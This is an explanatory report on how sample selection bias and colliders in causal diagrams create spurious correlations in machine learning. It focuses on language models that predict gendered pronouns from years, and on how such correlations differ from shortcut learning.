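# How underspecified learning tasks produce spurious correlations through sample selection bias

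## Causal diagrams, common effects and sample selection

Sample selection bias occurs when the cases in a dataset differ systematically from the population they represent. In machine learning, it can lead a model to learn a correlation between an input and a label even though nothing in the input causes the label. This spurious correlation holds in the training data but disappears or changes outside it.

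McMilin (2024), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, had a range of language models fill the blank in sentences such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager." The sentence doesn't indicate the teenager's gender, so changing the year should not change the odds of "he" and "she". But the models' odds did change with the year. McMilin hypothesizes that in sources such as Wikipedia, gender may have had a stronger effect on who got written about in earlier times than in recent ones. If so, this selection would make year and gender correlated in the text even though they are unrelated in the population.

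The hypothesis is hard to check directly because nobody outside the laboratories can inspect most of the training data. But the general mechanism is well understood, and causal diagrams, a notation used in causal inference, make it easy to see.

### Arrows and paths

A causal diagram is a graph whose nodes stand for variables and whose arrows run from cause to effect. An arrow from A to B means that if A had been different, the expected value or the probability of B would have been different too (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022, *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*). No chain of arrows may lead back to where it started, so the diagram is usually called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. If two variables affect each other, as chronic pain and depression can, the diagram includes each of them twice, at an earlier and a later time.

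A researcher who leaves an arrow out of a causal diagram is claiming that one variable has no direct effect on another, so the missing arrows matter as much as the drawn ones. A diagram is therefore a theory about the world, and two researchers may reasonably draw different diagrams for the same question.

A path is any unbroken route between two nodes, regardless of which way the arrows point. Association travels along open paths but not blocked ones. Whether a path is open depends on which variables the analyst holds fixed, or "conditions on". An analyst can condition on a variable by keeping only the cases with one value of it, comparing cases within groups that share a value, or including it in a regression.

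Suppose rain wets a football pitch and a wet pitch cancels the match. Rain and cancellation are then correlated through the path rain → wet pitch → cancellation. If rain has no other way of stopping a match, then among days when the pitch was wet, knowing whether it rained doesn't help predict whether the match was cancelled, because holding the middle variable of a chain fixed blocks the path.

A common cause behaves the same way. In *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias*, the philosopher Price (2026) imagines two rare diseases of mice, both due to faults in the genes for white hair, so that grey mice never get either. If, to use invented numbers, half the mice are white and a white mouse has a 10% chance of each disease, independently, then 5% of all mice have the first disease. Among mice with the second disease, 10% have the first, because they are all white. One disease therefore predicts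 the other, though neither causes the other. Among white mice alone, 10% have the first disease whether or not they have the second, so the correlation disappears.

Conditioning on a common effect does the reverse, and can make independent causes dependent. Rain and sprinklers both wet the pitch but are otherwise unrelated. Once you know that the pitch is wet, though, learning that the sprinklers were off makes rain much more likely. Shrier and Platt (2008) give this example in *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs* and stress that conditioning on an effect of the common effect also makes the causes dependent. Muddy boots in the changing room are a sign of a wet pitch, so someone who has seen only the boots can make the same inference. A common effect is called a collider because two arrows of the path collide there.

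Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, use the formal version of these rules, known as d-separation. A set Z of held-fixed variables blocks a path if either of these is true:

- the path contains a node in Z that sends out an arrow along the path (the middle of a chain, or a common cause);
- the path contains a collider, and neither that collider nor anything it causes is in Z.

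A single blockage anywhere on a path blocks the whole path. Conditioning on a common cause removes a misleading correlation, but conditioning on more variables is not always safer, because conditioning on a common effect creates such a correlation.

### Berkson's hospital

The best-known example of a manufactured correlation comes from Joseph Berkson, a medical statistician who pointed out in the 1940s that diseases unrelated in the general population can look related among hospital patients. The counts below are invented to show how. In a town of 10,000 people, 10% have kidney stones and, independently, 10% have pneumonia. Either condition makes a hospital stay more likely.

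| Condition | People in town | Share admitted | People in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney stones and pneumonia | 100 | 75% | 75 |
| Kidney stones only | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| Pneumonia only | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 10% | 810 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,785 |

In the town, pneumonia is equally common among people with kidney stones (100 of 1,000) and without them (900 of 9,000). In the hospital, 75 of the 525 patients with kidney stones have pneumonia (14%), compared with 450 of the 1,260 patients without them (36%). A doctor who saw only the hospital's patients might conclude that kidney stones protect against pneumonia.

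Kidney stones don't protect against pneumonia, but they can appear to among hospital inpatients. A patient without kidney stones is in hospital for some other reason, and pneumonia is a common one, while a patient with kidney stones already has a reason to be there. Admission is the collider, a common effect of both conditions, and a doctor who looks only at inpatients holds it fixed.

The pattern is much weaker among the people who stayed at home, where 5.3% of those with kidney stones have pneumonia, compared with 5.8% of those without. So the correlation is slightly negative outside the hospital, strongly negative inside it, and zero in the town as a whole. A hospital's billing records would show the correlation too, since a bill is an effect of admission. The strength and even the sign of the correlation depend on the admission rates.

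In early COVID-19 data, the people who got tested were disproportionately the severely ill, who were in hospital, and healthcare workers, who tested often because of their exposure. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* describes how, as a result, working in healthcare appeared to protect people against severe disease in the testing data. Anyone who believed this would have drawn a dangerous conclusion about who needed protection.

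A skewed sample can distort the associations between variables as well as the prevalence of a disease. Researchers often accept that the prevalence will be wrong but assume that the associations are largely unaffected. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) argues against that assumption for large health studies, where participation and dropout can both act as colliders. In the hospital table, selection makes pneumonia look more common than it is and also creates an association that does not exist in the general population.

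### The selection node

Economists came to the problem from another direction. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 1979, asked what happens when a researcher estimates the causes of wages from people who have a wage. A woman's market wage is on record only if she has a job, and she takes a job only if it is worth more to her than the alternative. Heckman wrote the expected wage among the women on record as

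E(Y₁ | X₁, selected) = X₁β₁ + E(U₁ | U₂ > −X₂β₂)

Here Y₁ is the wage, X₁ the measured factors that determine it, β₁ the size of their effects, and U₁ everything unmeasured that affects wages. A woman enters the data when X₂β₂ + U₂ is above zero, where X₂ holds the measured influences on whether she works and U₂ the unmeasured ones. If U₁ and U₂ are independent, the last term is zero and an ordinary regression on the working women gives the right coefficients. If they are not, the regression omits a term that varies with X₂, and any variable in X₂ can appear to have an effect on wages that it doesn't have.

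Heckman's example is children. Having children affects whether a woman works, and so it may appear to affect her wage even where it has no effect on wages at all. In a diagram, children and the unmeasured influences both point into "has a job", and everyone in the sample has a job. (The "specification error" in his title is an error in the regression equation, which leaves out a variable. It has nothing to do with whether an input contains enough information to settle a label.)

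Heckman also noted that analysts can cause selection bias. Keeping only families that stayed together throughout a survey biases the estimates in the same way as selection by the subjects themselves.

Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, represented selection in causal diagrams as a separate node, S. S equals 1 for cases that entered the dataset and 0 for the rest, and it receives an arrow from every variable that influences entry. In the hospital example, these arrows come from kidney stones and pneumonia, and in McMilin's account of the pronouns, they come from the year and the person's gender.

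With most variables an analyst can choose whether to condition on them. With S there is no choice, because the cases with S = 0 are missing. Whoever opens a dataset has already conditioned on S = 1, and every path on which S is a collider is open at that point (unless something else blocks it). The same goes for a model in training. It fits the frequencies in the rows it receives, so what it approximates is P(Y|X, S=1), the probability of the label given the input among selected cases. Its users generally want P(Y|X), the probability in the population where they mean to apply it. Bayes' rule connects the two:

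P(Y | X, S=1) = P(Y | X) × P(S=1 | X, Y) / P(S=1 | X)

A model that learns from the hospital's records to predict pneumonia from kidney stones gets the wrong probabilities. In the town, the true probability of pneumonia is 10% with or without kidney stones. People with both conditions enter the records at a rate of 0.75, and all people with kidney stones at a rate of 525/1,000, or 0.525. For someone with kidney stones, the model therefore learns a probability of 0.10 × 0.75 / 0.525, which is the 14% in the table. Among people without kidney stones, those with pneumonia enter at a rate of 0.50 and the whole group at 0.14, so the model learns 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.14, or 36%.

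Selection does not harm a predictor if entry into the sample depends only on the input. In that case P(S=1 | X, Y) equals P(S=1 | X), so the fraction in the formula is 1 and the model learns the correct P(Y | X) even from an unrepresentative sample. For example, a hospital that admitted people based only on whether they had kidney stones would overrepresent people with kidney stones, but its data would still give the correct 10%.

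Collecting more inpatient records does not remove the bias, because they are all selected in the same way. Testing on held-out records does not reveal it, because those records also have S = 1 and the model will score well on them because the same spurious correlation holds in them. Bareinboim and Pearl write that selection bias "can hardly be detected in either experimental or observational studies", and that randomised experiments do not remove it. Randomising a treatment removes only the arrows that point into the treatment. If patients then drop out because of side effects or because they feel worse, the arrows into S remain.

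Few datasets are random samples, but McMilin observes that sample selection bias has received less attention in deep learning than in medicine and epidemiology.

### Selection bias without a collider, and colliders without selection

Selection bias and collider bias occur together in the hospital example, but sources disagree on whether they are the same thing. The epidemiological article *A structural approach to selection bias* defines selection bias as the bias that comes from conditioning on common effects, and reserves "confounding" for the bias that comes from common causes. McMilin, citing the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, distinguishes selection bias from collider bias because either can occur without the other. This distinction is useful for diagnosing a dataset.

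Collider bias can easily occur without sample selection. Shrier and Platt ask whether warming up prevents sports injuries. In their diagram, a motivated, aggressive team warms up more and has more past injuries, while contact sports raise the risk of both past and new injuries. Previous injury is therefore a collider on a path from warming up to new injury. Including it in the regression opens that path and biases the estimate, even if the data cover every player. This mistake is easy to make because previous injury correlates with both warming up and new injury, so standard procedures for choosing variables would include it.

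Selection bias can also occur without a collider. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* (Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) divides selection bias into two types, of which Type I involves a collider. The paper's example is a study of breastfeeding and childhood asthma in Melbourne, where many families dropped out before the children reached six. If breastfeeding and asthma both affected who stayed, restricting the analysis to those who stayed would create an association between the two.

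Type II arises when an effect is real but differs in size between groups, and the sample's mix of groups differs from the population's. Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification*, give the example of a free fitness centre whose benefits the government measures through a digital survey that mostly well-off people answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the centre improves a health score by 2 points for well-off people and by 10 for poorer people, and that each group makes up half the country. The true average effect is 6 points, but a survey in which 90% of respondents are well-off gives an estimate of 2.8. The estimate is too low even though no spurious path has opened.

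Selection can also hide a correlation, which is usually called range restriction. If the laboratory in Price's example breeds only white mice, it holds the common cause fixed and will never notice that the two diseases are correlated. Whether selection creates or hides correlations, Price's test is the same: do the correlations in the selected cases differ from those in the larger set? Qiu and colleagues define selection bias more broadly, as any difference between the distribution of the variables among selected cases and in the population, P(V|S=1) ≠ P(V). By that definition, the sample from the hospital that admits patients based on kidney stones alone is biased, even though a model trained there would predict pneumonia correctly.

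Price also claims that selection can create a correlation without any causation. Suppose the binary digits of π and e are paired by position, and the four combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 are equally common. The paired digits are then uncorrelated. If every pair with two 1s is removed, a 1 in π guarantees a 0 in e, and the correlation coefficient changes from 0 to −0.5. Because digits of π do not cause anything, Price proposes the wider term "Correlator" for any variable that induces correlations when someone holds it fixed. Colliders are the most familiar kind. He needs the wider concept for a more ambitious argument, that certain puzzling correlations in quantum physics are artefacts of selection, but this report does not rely on that argument.

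The filter "not both 1" is itself a function of the two digits, so it seems right to draw it with two incoming arrows, like any other collider. The remaining disagreement is mostly over whether to call those arrows causal, which makes little difference to someone working with a dataset. A cleaning script that drops rows based on the values in two columns will correlate those columns just as an admissions desk does, and it belongs in the diagram as part of S.

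## Deciding whether the input determines the label

Selection cannot distort a label that the input fully determines. If every case with input X has label Y, then so does every selected case with that input, regardless of how it was selected. For example, the missing word in "In 1953, my aunt was a teenager and ___ played chess" is "she", whether the sentence comes from Wikipedia or anywhere else. The sentence "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" doesn't determine the gender, so the model may use the year to predict it. Anyone who suspects that selection has created a correlation should therefore first ask how fully the input determines the label.

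### Tasks with a missing cause

McMilin calls a task unspecified if the input contains no cause of the label (written X ↛ Y). A task is well-specified if the input contains enough of the label's causes to determine it. A task is underspecified if it splits into well-specified and unspecified parts.

The sentence about the teenager splits in this way. It makes clear that the missing word refers to a person, but not whether that person is male or female. The two parts appear as separate factors in the probability of "she":

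P("she" | sentence) = P(gendered pronoun | sentence) × P("she" | gendered pronoun, sentence)

Suppose a model assigns "he" and "she" a combined probability of 80%, split evenly, so "she" gets 40%. Changing the year in the input raises "she" to 44%. The combined probability could have risen to 88%, still split evenly, or it could have stayed at 80%, with "she" now getting 55% of it. Only the second change shows a correlation between year and gender.

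The earlier paper *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) described an underspecified task more loosely, as one with "multiple equally plausible predictions". But the possible answers don't have to be equally plausible. If 10% of a town has pneumonia and the records contain nothing related to it, the correct prediction for everyone is a 10% chance of pneumonia. "No pneumonia" is then nine times as likely as "pneumonia", but the task is still unspecified.

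Users frequently give language models unspecified tasks. The Finnish pronoun "hän" can mean either "he" or "she", so a model translating it into English often has to choose one without any evidence. But models acquire selection bias during training, so McMilin's explanation requires that training also include unspecified tasks.

GPT-style models learn by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Take the text "In 1953, she was a teenager and lived with her mother." When the model predicts "her", the earlier "she" settles the gender. When it predicts "she", it has only "In 1953," to go on. Many words would sound natural there, but training rewards only the one the author wrote. The model can at best learn how often each word follows each year in the corpus, and those frequencies depend on who got written about. The same problem arises for models such as BERT,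 which learn by filling in blanks, when the blank falls on the only gendered word in a passage. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, assumes that this happens naturally during training.

McMilin acknowledges that she presumes this and has not observed it, since she had no access to the training of most of the models. The presumption is plausible but could fail in many individual cases. A Wikipedia biography usually starts with a name, and a name like Margaret gives the model a strong clue to gender well before the first pronoun. Someone could test the presumption on a public corpus by counting how many gendered pronouns appear with no earlier clue in the same training sequence.

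### Components with a constant probability

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, reach a similar idea without mentioning causes of the label. They study models that predict acute coronary syndrome from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Acute coronary syndrome is a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart muscle. It includes STEMI, a kind of heart attack that produces a characteristic pattern on the ECG. It also includes unstable angina, in which the heart muscle is short of blood but blood tests show no damage and the ECG can be normal.

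They therefore write the label as Y = Y_R ∨ Y_U, meaning that a patient counts as positive if either component is present. In the idealised case,

P(Y_R = 1 | X = x) = p_R(x)

P(Y_U = 1 | X = x) = π_U

The probability of the first component depends on the ECG, x, while the probability of the second is π_U for every ECG. Schubert and colleagues call the second component "unrecoverable", but "unspecified" is safer because the theory of selection bias uses "recoverable" for a distribution that an analyst can compute from selected data.

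Suppose that 3% of patients have the unspecified component and that nobody has both components. A patient whose ECG suggests a 1% risk of the first component then has a total risk of 4%, and one whose ECG suggests 60% has a total risk of 63%. The unspecified component adds 3 percentage points to everyone's risk, so it doesn't change which patient ranks higher.

The probability of Y_U has to be constant in the target population. Among the patients whom doctors chose to test, it may well vary with the ECG, because selection can create this correlation. An analyst who has data only on tested patients therefore can't check whether the definition holds by looking for a correlation. They need medical knowledge, or information about untested patients.

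In the pronoun task, every missing pronoun has a well-specified part and an unspecified part, whereas the ECG label covers both patients whose condition is visible in the input and patients whose condition isn't. The statistical definition also allows for degrees, and Schubert and colleagues apply their argument to "weakly recoverable" components, about which the ECG carries a little information.

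### When the label causes the input

Taken literally, McMilin's definition gives the wrong answer for image classification. In a photograph of a cow, the cow causes the pixels, not the other way around, so the input contains no cause of the label. The task should then count as unspecified, even though anyone who looks at the photograph can see what the label is.

If the label is whatever an annotator wrote after looking at a photograph, the photograph caused the label. The same isn't true of an ECG labelled for a blocked coronary artery, because doctors confirm the blockage by angiography, an X-ray examination of the arteries. The ECG contains an effect of the blockage and no cause of it, but it can still be good evidence.

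The arrow from input to label is questionable even for pronouns. McMilin assumes that the text causes the pronoun, on the grounds that later words can't cause earlier ones in GPT-style training and that a few masked words are unlikely to cause the many around them. But in one of her test sentences, "The female engineer said that ___ would need more time to complete the project," the engineer's gender leads the writer to use both "female" and "she". McMilin's own diagram of well-specified pronoun tasks also shows gender as a common cause of the text and the pronoun.

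So the definition has to mean that the input contains no information about the label or its causes. For a model that predicts lung cancer, such information could be a smoking history (a cause), a shadow on an X-ray (an effect of the cancer) or tobacco-stained fingers (another effect of smoking). Any of these makes the label more predictable, though stained fingers are far from determining it.

In a causal diagram, this means that every path between X and Y is blocked in the target population, before conditioning on the selection node S. X and Y are then independent, so P(Y|X) is the same for every input, as the statistical definition requires. Conversely, if X and Y are independent, every path between them is blocked, unless the associations along two open paths cancel exactly, which is unlikely.

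### Underspecified training pipelines

In its more common machine learning sense, "underspecification" describes a pipeline, the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) calls a pipeline underspecified if it can return many distinct predictors that do equally well on held-out data. These predictors may behave quite differently in use.

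*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. All fifty did about equally well on the standard test images, but their accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more on some tests that used pixelated, blurred or otherwise corrupted images. The paper also describes language models trained with different seeds. Some relied much more than others on the correlation between gender and occupation, for instance when working out whom a pronoun refers to.

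Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use the word for datasets. Suppose that every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that looks at the animal and one that looks at the background will both get perfect scores. Lee and colleagues define the near-optimal set as all functions whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most some small ε:

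F^ε = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε }

Held-out photographs from the same source can't show whether a classifier recognises cows or their usual background, but a single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert can. One method trains several classifiers that fit the labelled data but make different predictions on unlabelled data from the target population, then uses a few labels from that population to choose among them.

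The cow photographs are well-specified in McMilin's sense, because the animal is in the picture. D'Amour and colleagues point out that in perception tasks the input is often enough to recover the label. The cow dataset, however, lacks evidence about which rule to use. By contrast, no rule can work out the gender in "In 1953, ___ was a teenager", but the training data favour predicting each pronoun at its frequency in that context among the selected texts. A model that predicted anything else would do worse on held-out text from the same corpus.

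Lee and colleagues say their method won't produce diverse functions when only one function achieves a low training loss, so it probably won't help much here. But the two meanings are easy to confuse. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists selection biases that lead to spurious correlations, including datasets that several hypotheses fit equally well.

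Retraining with a new seed should give different results under the two meanings. If the pipeline is underspecified, the held-out score should stay about the same while the model's reliance on the suspicious feature changes. If selection created the correlation, the correlation is part of the training distribution, and each new model should learn it with the same sign and roughly the same strength. For this reason, D'Amour and colleagues classify selection bias as a "structural" failure and expect identically trained predictors to share the defect.

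Retraining with different seeds is therefore a useful test for anyone who has the compute, but it isn't decisive. A correlation that appears with every seed might be real, or it might be a shortcut so easy to learn that every model learns it. Variation between seeds doesn't rule out selection bias either. Few authors write "In 1801, ___ will be a teenager", and models trained with different seeds may extrapolate differently to such unusual sentences. Both problems can also occur together, when the text doesn't determine the gender and the pipeline doesn't determine how much weight the model puts on occupation.

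### Checking a particular input

The definitions suggest four steps for someone with a specific input and label:

1. List the causes of the label.
2. Ask which of them leave a trace in the input, directly or through the label itself.
3. Ask whether an informed person who saw only the input could beat the base rate in the target population.
4. Add the missing cause and see whether the answer becomes fixed.

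The second step can split a seemingly single label into several. Schubert and colleagues give the example of breast cancer. Ductal carcinoma in situ often appears on a mammogram as tiny calcium deposits, while invasive lobular carcinoma may not be visible at all. "Breast cancer" is therefore an underspecified label for a model whose only input is mammograms.

The result of the third step depends on which population the base rate comes from. McMilin points out that if you have to guess the gender of a random person born in 1801, you may as well toss a coin. If the person comes from a random Wikipedia page, you can do better by guessing "male". A tester who has Wikipedia in mind will conclude that birth year is informative about gender in general, when it is informative only about the people selected for Wikipedia.

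Any fluent reader is informed enough to judge whether a short sentence determines its label. With medical images and recordings, a doctor's inability to tell the label is weaker evidence that the input doesn't determine it, because a model may detect a trace that no doctor can see.

McMilin's extended version of Winogender, a set of test sentences about pronouns and occupations, is good practice for the whole procedure. In the original sentences nothing settled the pronoun's gender, so she added versions that mention a man or a woman. The eight sentences about a doctor all begin "The doctor told", followed by one of four listeners and one of two endings:

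| Listener | "that ___ would be on vacation next week" | "that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination" |
|---|---|---|
| the man | Unspecified | Well-specified |
| the woman | Unspecified | Well-specified |
| someone | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| the patient | Unspecified | Unspecified |

The gender of the person the pronoun refers to determines the pronoun's gender. In the vacation sentences that person is the doctor, so "man" and "woman" don't help, because they describe someone else. A program that searched for gendered words would get two of these four sentences wrong. In the vaccination sentences the pronoun refers to the listener, so "man" or "woman" gives the pronoun's gender. Both readings depend on the reader's knowledge of what doctors tell people. Grammatically, the doctor could be telling the man about the man's own vacation, but few readers would take it that way.

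The third step is less clear-cut for the vacation sentences. Occupation and gender are correlated in the real world, so an informed person who knows that the pronoun refers to a doctor might guess the gender better than chance. On the strict reading, the word "doctor" is therefore a faint trace of gender. McMilin still counts these sentences as unspecified because they contain nothing about this particular doctor's gender. A fairer base rate is the proportion of women among doctors, and nothing else in the sentence helps a reader beat that.

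Adding the missing cause confirms the classification. In "The female doctor told the man that ___ would be on vacation next week", the blank must be "she", and changing "female" to "male" changes the answer to "he". Replacing "someone" with "the woman" also determines the pronoun in the vaccination sentence. If the pronoun had still been undetermined after the change, the list of causes from the first step would have been incomplete.

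## Telling selection-induced correlations from shortcuts with causal diagrams

Suppose one model predicts "he" more often for sentences about 1853 than for sentences about 1953, and another recognises cows by the grass around them. Both rely on an unintended correlation, and both will pass a test on held-out data from the same source as their training data. But the correlations arise in different ways, and a remedy for one may not work for the other. For instance, rebalancing the training data can break some shortcuts, but McMilin argues that it can't remove a selection-induced correlation from an unspecified task.

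### Shortcut learning

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify the objects by position instead of shape, so it did very well on new pictures that followed the same pattern, but no better than random guessing on pictures where position no longer went with shape.

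At least three rules would have sorted the training pictures: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three also work on held-out pictures of the same kind, but only the shape rule still works when the sizes and positions change. Geirhos and colleagues call shape the intended feature. They define a shortcut feature as one that helps a model do well on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from a different one. They admit that what counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder", although people usually agree about stars and moons.

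The network could have used shape, the intended feature, which was present in every picture, but position was easier to learn. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to the "Principle of Least Effort" in linguistics, which describes how speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane". Which features are easy to learn depends on the learner. A convolutional network could not have used the position shortcut because it applies the same small filters all over an image.

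Shortcuts can be dangerous in medicine. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, but had learned little about the lungs, even though they were in every image. Knowing how common pneumonia was at each hospital was enough for fairly good predictions.

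### McMilin's four diagrams

McMilin uses four causal diagrams, (a) to (d), to distinguish shortcuts from correlations induced by selection. In all of them, X is the model's input text, Y is the pronoun it has to predict and G is the person's gender.

Diagram (a) fits a sentence such as "The female engineer said that ___ would need more time to complete the project." Gender affects both the text and the pronoun, and the text affects the pronoun. The diagram also has a second common cause of text and pronoun, B, which represents the link between occupation and gender. There are three paths from X to Y:

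- X → Y
- X ← G → Y
- X ← B → Y

None of the three paths contains a collider, so all three are open. The text determines the pronoun, so a model could ignore B and still be right every time. McMilin uses the diagram to represent shortcut learning, in which the model relies mostly on B anyway.

One could also draw occupation as something that a person's gender influences, through schooling or discrimination, rather than as a separate cause of the pronoun. The path would then be X ← B ← G → Y, which is also open, so the choice makes little difference here.

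Without the word "female", the sentence fits diagram (b). The text no longer reveals the engineer's gender, so the arrow from G to X is gone. The arrow from X to Y is also gone. Gender still determines the pronoun, but no path from X passes through G, so the only path left between X and Y is X ← B → Y. McMilin suggests that the missing information may amplify the occupational bias compared with diagram (a). This seems likely, since a model that has learned to use both "female" and "engineer" can now use only "engineer".

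Diagrams (c) and (d) have the same arrows as each other and fit the sentence "In 1953, ___ was a teenager." It mentions no occupation, so B drops out. In its place is W, a gender-neutral circumstance such as the year or the place. W affects the text, since the text mentions it. Both W and G affect the selection node S, and G still affects the pronoun. The only path is

X ← W → S ← G → Y

Diagram (c) is for models that fill in blanks, such as BERT, and diagram (d) is for GPT-style models, which have even less context to predict from at the start of a text.

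A single sentence can combine these paths. "In 1953, the engineer said that ___ would need more time" contains both an occupation and a year, and either may shift the model's odds of "he" and "she". Researchers who use such sentences to measure occupational bias may therefore also measure some of the year's effect without noticing. McMilin warns that this could confound existing tests of gender bias.

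### How selection opens the path

S is a collider, so this path is blocked in the population and open in the data. Suppose that women's access to the education, money and positions that get people written about was once much worse than men's. The association then reaches the pronoun in four steps:

1. The text mentions a year, so a model that reads X learns W.
2. Everyone in the data has S = 1, because an author chose to write about them.
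3. Among such people, the share of women differs from year to year, so W is informative about G.
4. Gender determines the pronoun, so W is informative about Y.

Some invented figures illustrate the third step. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women lived in a town in 1850, and again in 1990. Authors chose 40 of the men to write about in each year, but only 10 of the women in 1850 and 30 in 1990. Women then make up 20% of the people in the data for 1850 (10 of 50) and 43% for 1990 (30 of 70), although they made up half of the town in both years.

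It isn't enough that women have less access than men. If authors had written about 10 women in 1990 as well, women would make up 20% of the data in both years. A model would predict "she" too rarely, but it would have no reason to pay attention to the year. More generally, year and gender stay independent among the selected cases if the probability of selection is one factor that depends on the year multiplied by another that depends on gender:

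P(S=1 | W, G) = f(W) × g(G)

So two arrows into S open the path, but how much association it carries depends on the selection rates. McMilin's account meets the requirement because she supposes that access became less unequal over time, and by different amounts in different places, so place can also serve as W. She also applies the idea to Reddit, where people write the text themselves. There W is a forum devoted to a topic, and its moderators may run it in a way that discourages women from taking part, even if the topic interests both sexes equally.

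In *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, McMilin drew access as a separate node, Z. Year and gender both point to Z, and Z points to S. S is an effect of the collider, like the muddy boots in the football example, so selecting on S links year and gender even though nobody recorded who had access.

That earlier diagram had one more arrow, from access to the text, because access to resources shapes a person's life and so what others write about it. The arrow creates a second path, X ← Z ← G → Y, which is open in the whole population. For example, a text that mentions a university degree in 1850 is probably about a man, even if its subject was picked at random from everyone alive at the time. McMilin's later diagrams leave this arrow out, which is reasonable for a sentence as bare as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager", but the arrow belongs in a diagram for full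 biographies.

The diagram also omits any path from year to pronoun that bypasses gender, and this omission is easier to dispute because English usage has changed. Older books often used "he" for a person of unknown gender, and texts that mention early years tend to be older. Changing usage could therefore link year and pronoun without any selection, along the path X ← W → Y. It wouldn't explain why McMilin found a similar correlation between pronouns and countries, and it seems less likely to matter in sentences about particular people. Still, someone who only has the model's outputs can't verify each arrow in the diagram.

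### Least effort and last resort

McMilin contrasts shortcuts, which follow the "Principle of Least Effort", with what she calls a "method of last resort". A model takes a shortcut when it could have used the intended feature but another was easier to learn. It resorts to the year when the input contains no intended feature.

The star-and-moon network could have used shape without losing training accuracy, since shape and position sorted the training pictures equally well. By contrast, a model that gives "he" and "she" the same odds in every year fits the pronoun data worse than one that uses the year, although the same-odds rule is right for the population. A better learner might discover shape by itself, but on the pronoun data it would probably just fit the year more closely.

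An experiment with artificial data gives this some support. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) generated points that depended on two binary variables, A and B, where A influenced B. They trained small networks to predict A and measured how much these relied on features of B, which were informative only while the correlation between A and B held. When the intended features determined A through a complicated rule, larger networks relied less on B, as one would expect if networks use B because the intended rule is hard to learn. When the groups of points overlapped, so that the intended features couldn't fully determine A, larger networks relied more on B, at least if few training examples broke the correlation.

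The overlapping version only partly matches the pronoun example, because its intended features still carried some information about A, and the correlation between A and B came from a causal effect instead of selection. Still, it suggests that making a model bigger may help with shortcuts but not with missing information.

McMilin also compares the correlations. Those behind shortcuts often hold in the world. For example, cows tend to stand on grass, and summaries tend to reuse words from the original text. The correlation between year and gender, by contrast, is false in the population to which the model will apply it. Whether a correlation holds in the world is a useful clue but not a reliable test, since some shortcuts also rest on correlations that exist only in the dataset, such as stars appearing at the top right.

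Adding the missing cause to the text separates selection-induced correlations from shortcuts more clearly. If the sentence becomes "In 1953, my aunt was a teenager and ___ played chess", the word "aunt" reveals G. G is a common cause of S and Y on the path X ← W → S ← G → Y, so holding it fixed blocks the path. The selected data still contain more men in the early years, but once the reader knows that the person is a woman, the year gives no further information about the missing word. If a model has learned what "aunt" means, its prediction should no longer depend on the year.

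In shortcut learning, the input already contains the cause. Every picture of a cow contains a cow, and a classifier that relies on the grass does so anyway. Changing its predictions therefore requires removing the shortcut or changing the training. Diagram (b) is an intermediate case. Adding "female" to the sentence about the engineer turns diagram (b) into diagram (a), but whether the model then stops relying on the occupation depends on how it weighs the two words.

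If the year still affects the model's prediction after the gender is known, the model is using the year as a shortcut. This can happen even though selection created the correlation, because many training sentences contain both a year and a word like "aunt". If the year is easier to learn, the model could use it in those sentences too.

### Two separate questions

Adding the missing cause therefore shows whether a model used a correlation only because it lacked better evidence, but not where the correlation came from. A model may stop relying on "engineer" once it sees "female", even though the correlation between gender and engineering is real. Diagnosing a correlation requires checking both whether the input contains the label's causes (or other direct evidence of the label) and whether the association comes from a common cause or from selection.

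| | Common cause | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Well-specified | Telling waterbirds from landbirds by the background | Detecting COVID-19 from the sharpness of an X-ray |
| Unspecified | Predicting diet from a knee X-ray | Predicting a pronoun from a year |

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of shortcut learning, makes a distinction that corresponds to the columns. A correlation between an irrelevant input feature and the label is "world-induced" if it already exists in the true distribution of cases in the world, and "sampling-induced" if it arises because the dataset samples a distorted version of that distribution.

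The survey illustrates a world-induced correlation with a classifier that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds really do spend more time near water. The survey treats a bird's appearance and abilities as a common cause of its habitat and its class. The task is well-specified because the bird is in the picture, but a model that relies on the water will misclassify a landbird standing in front of a lake. The survey adds that relevance depends on the task, so the background would be the intended feature if the goal were to classify photographs by habitat.

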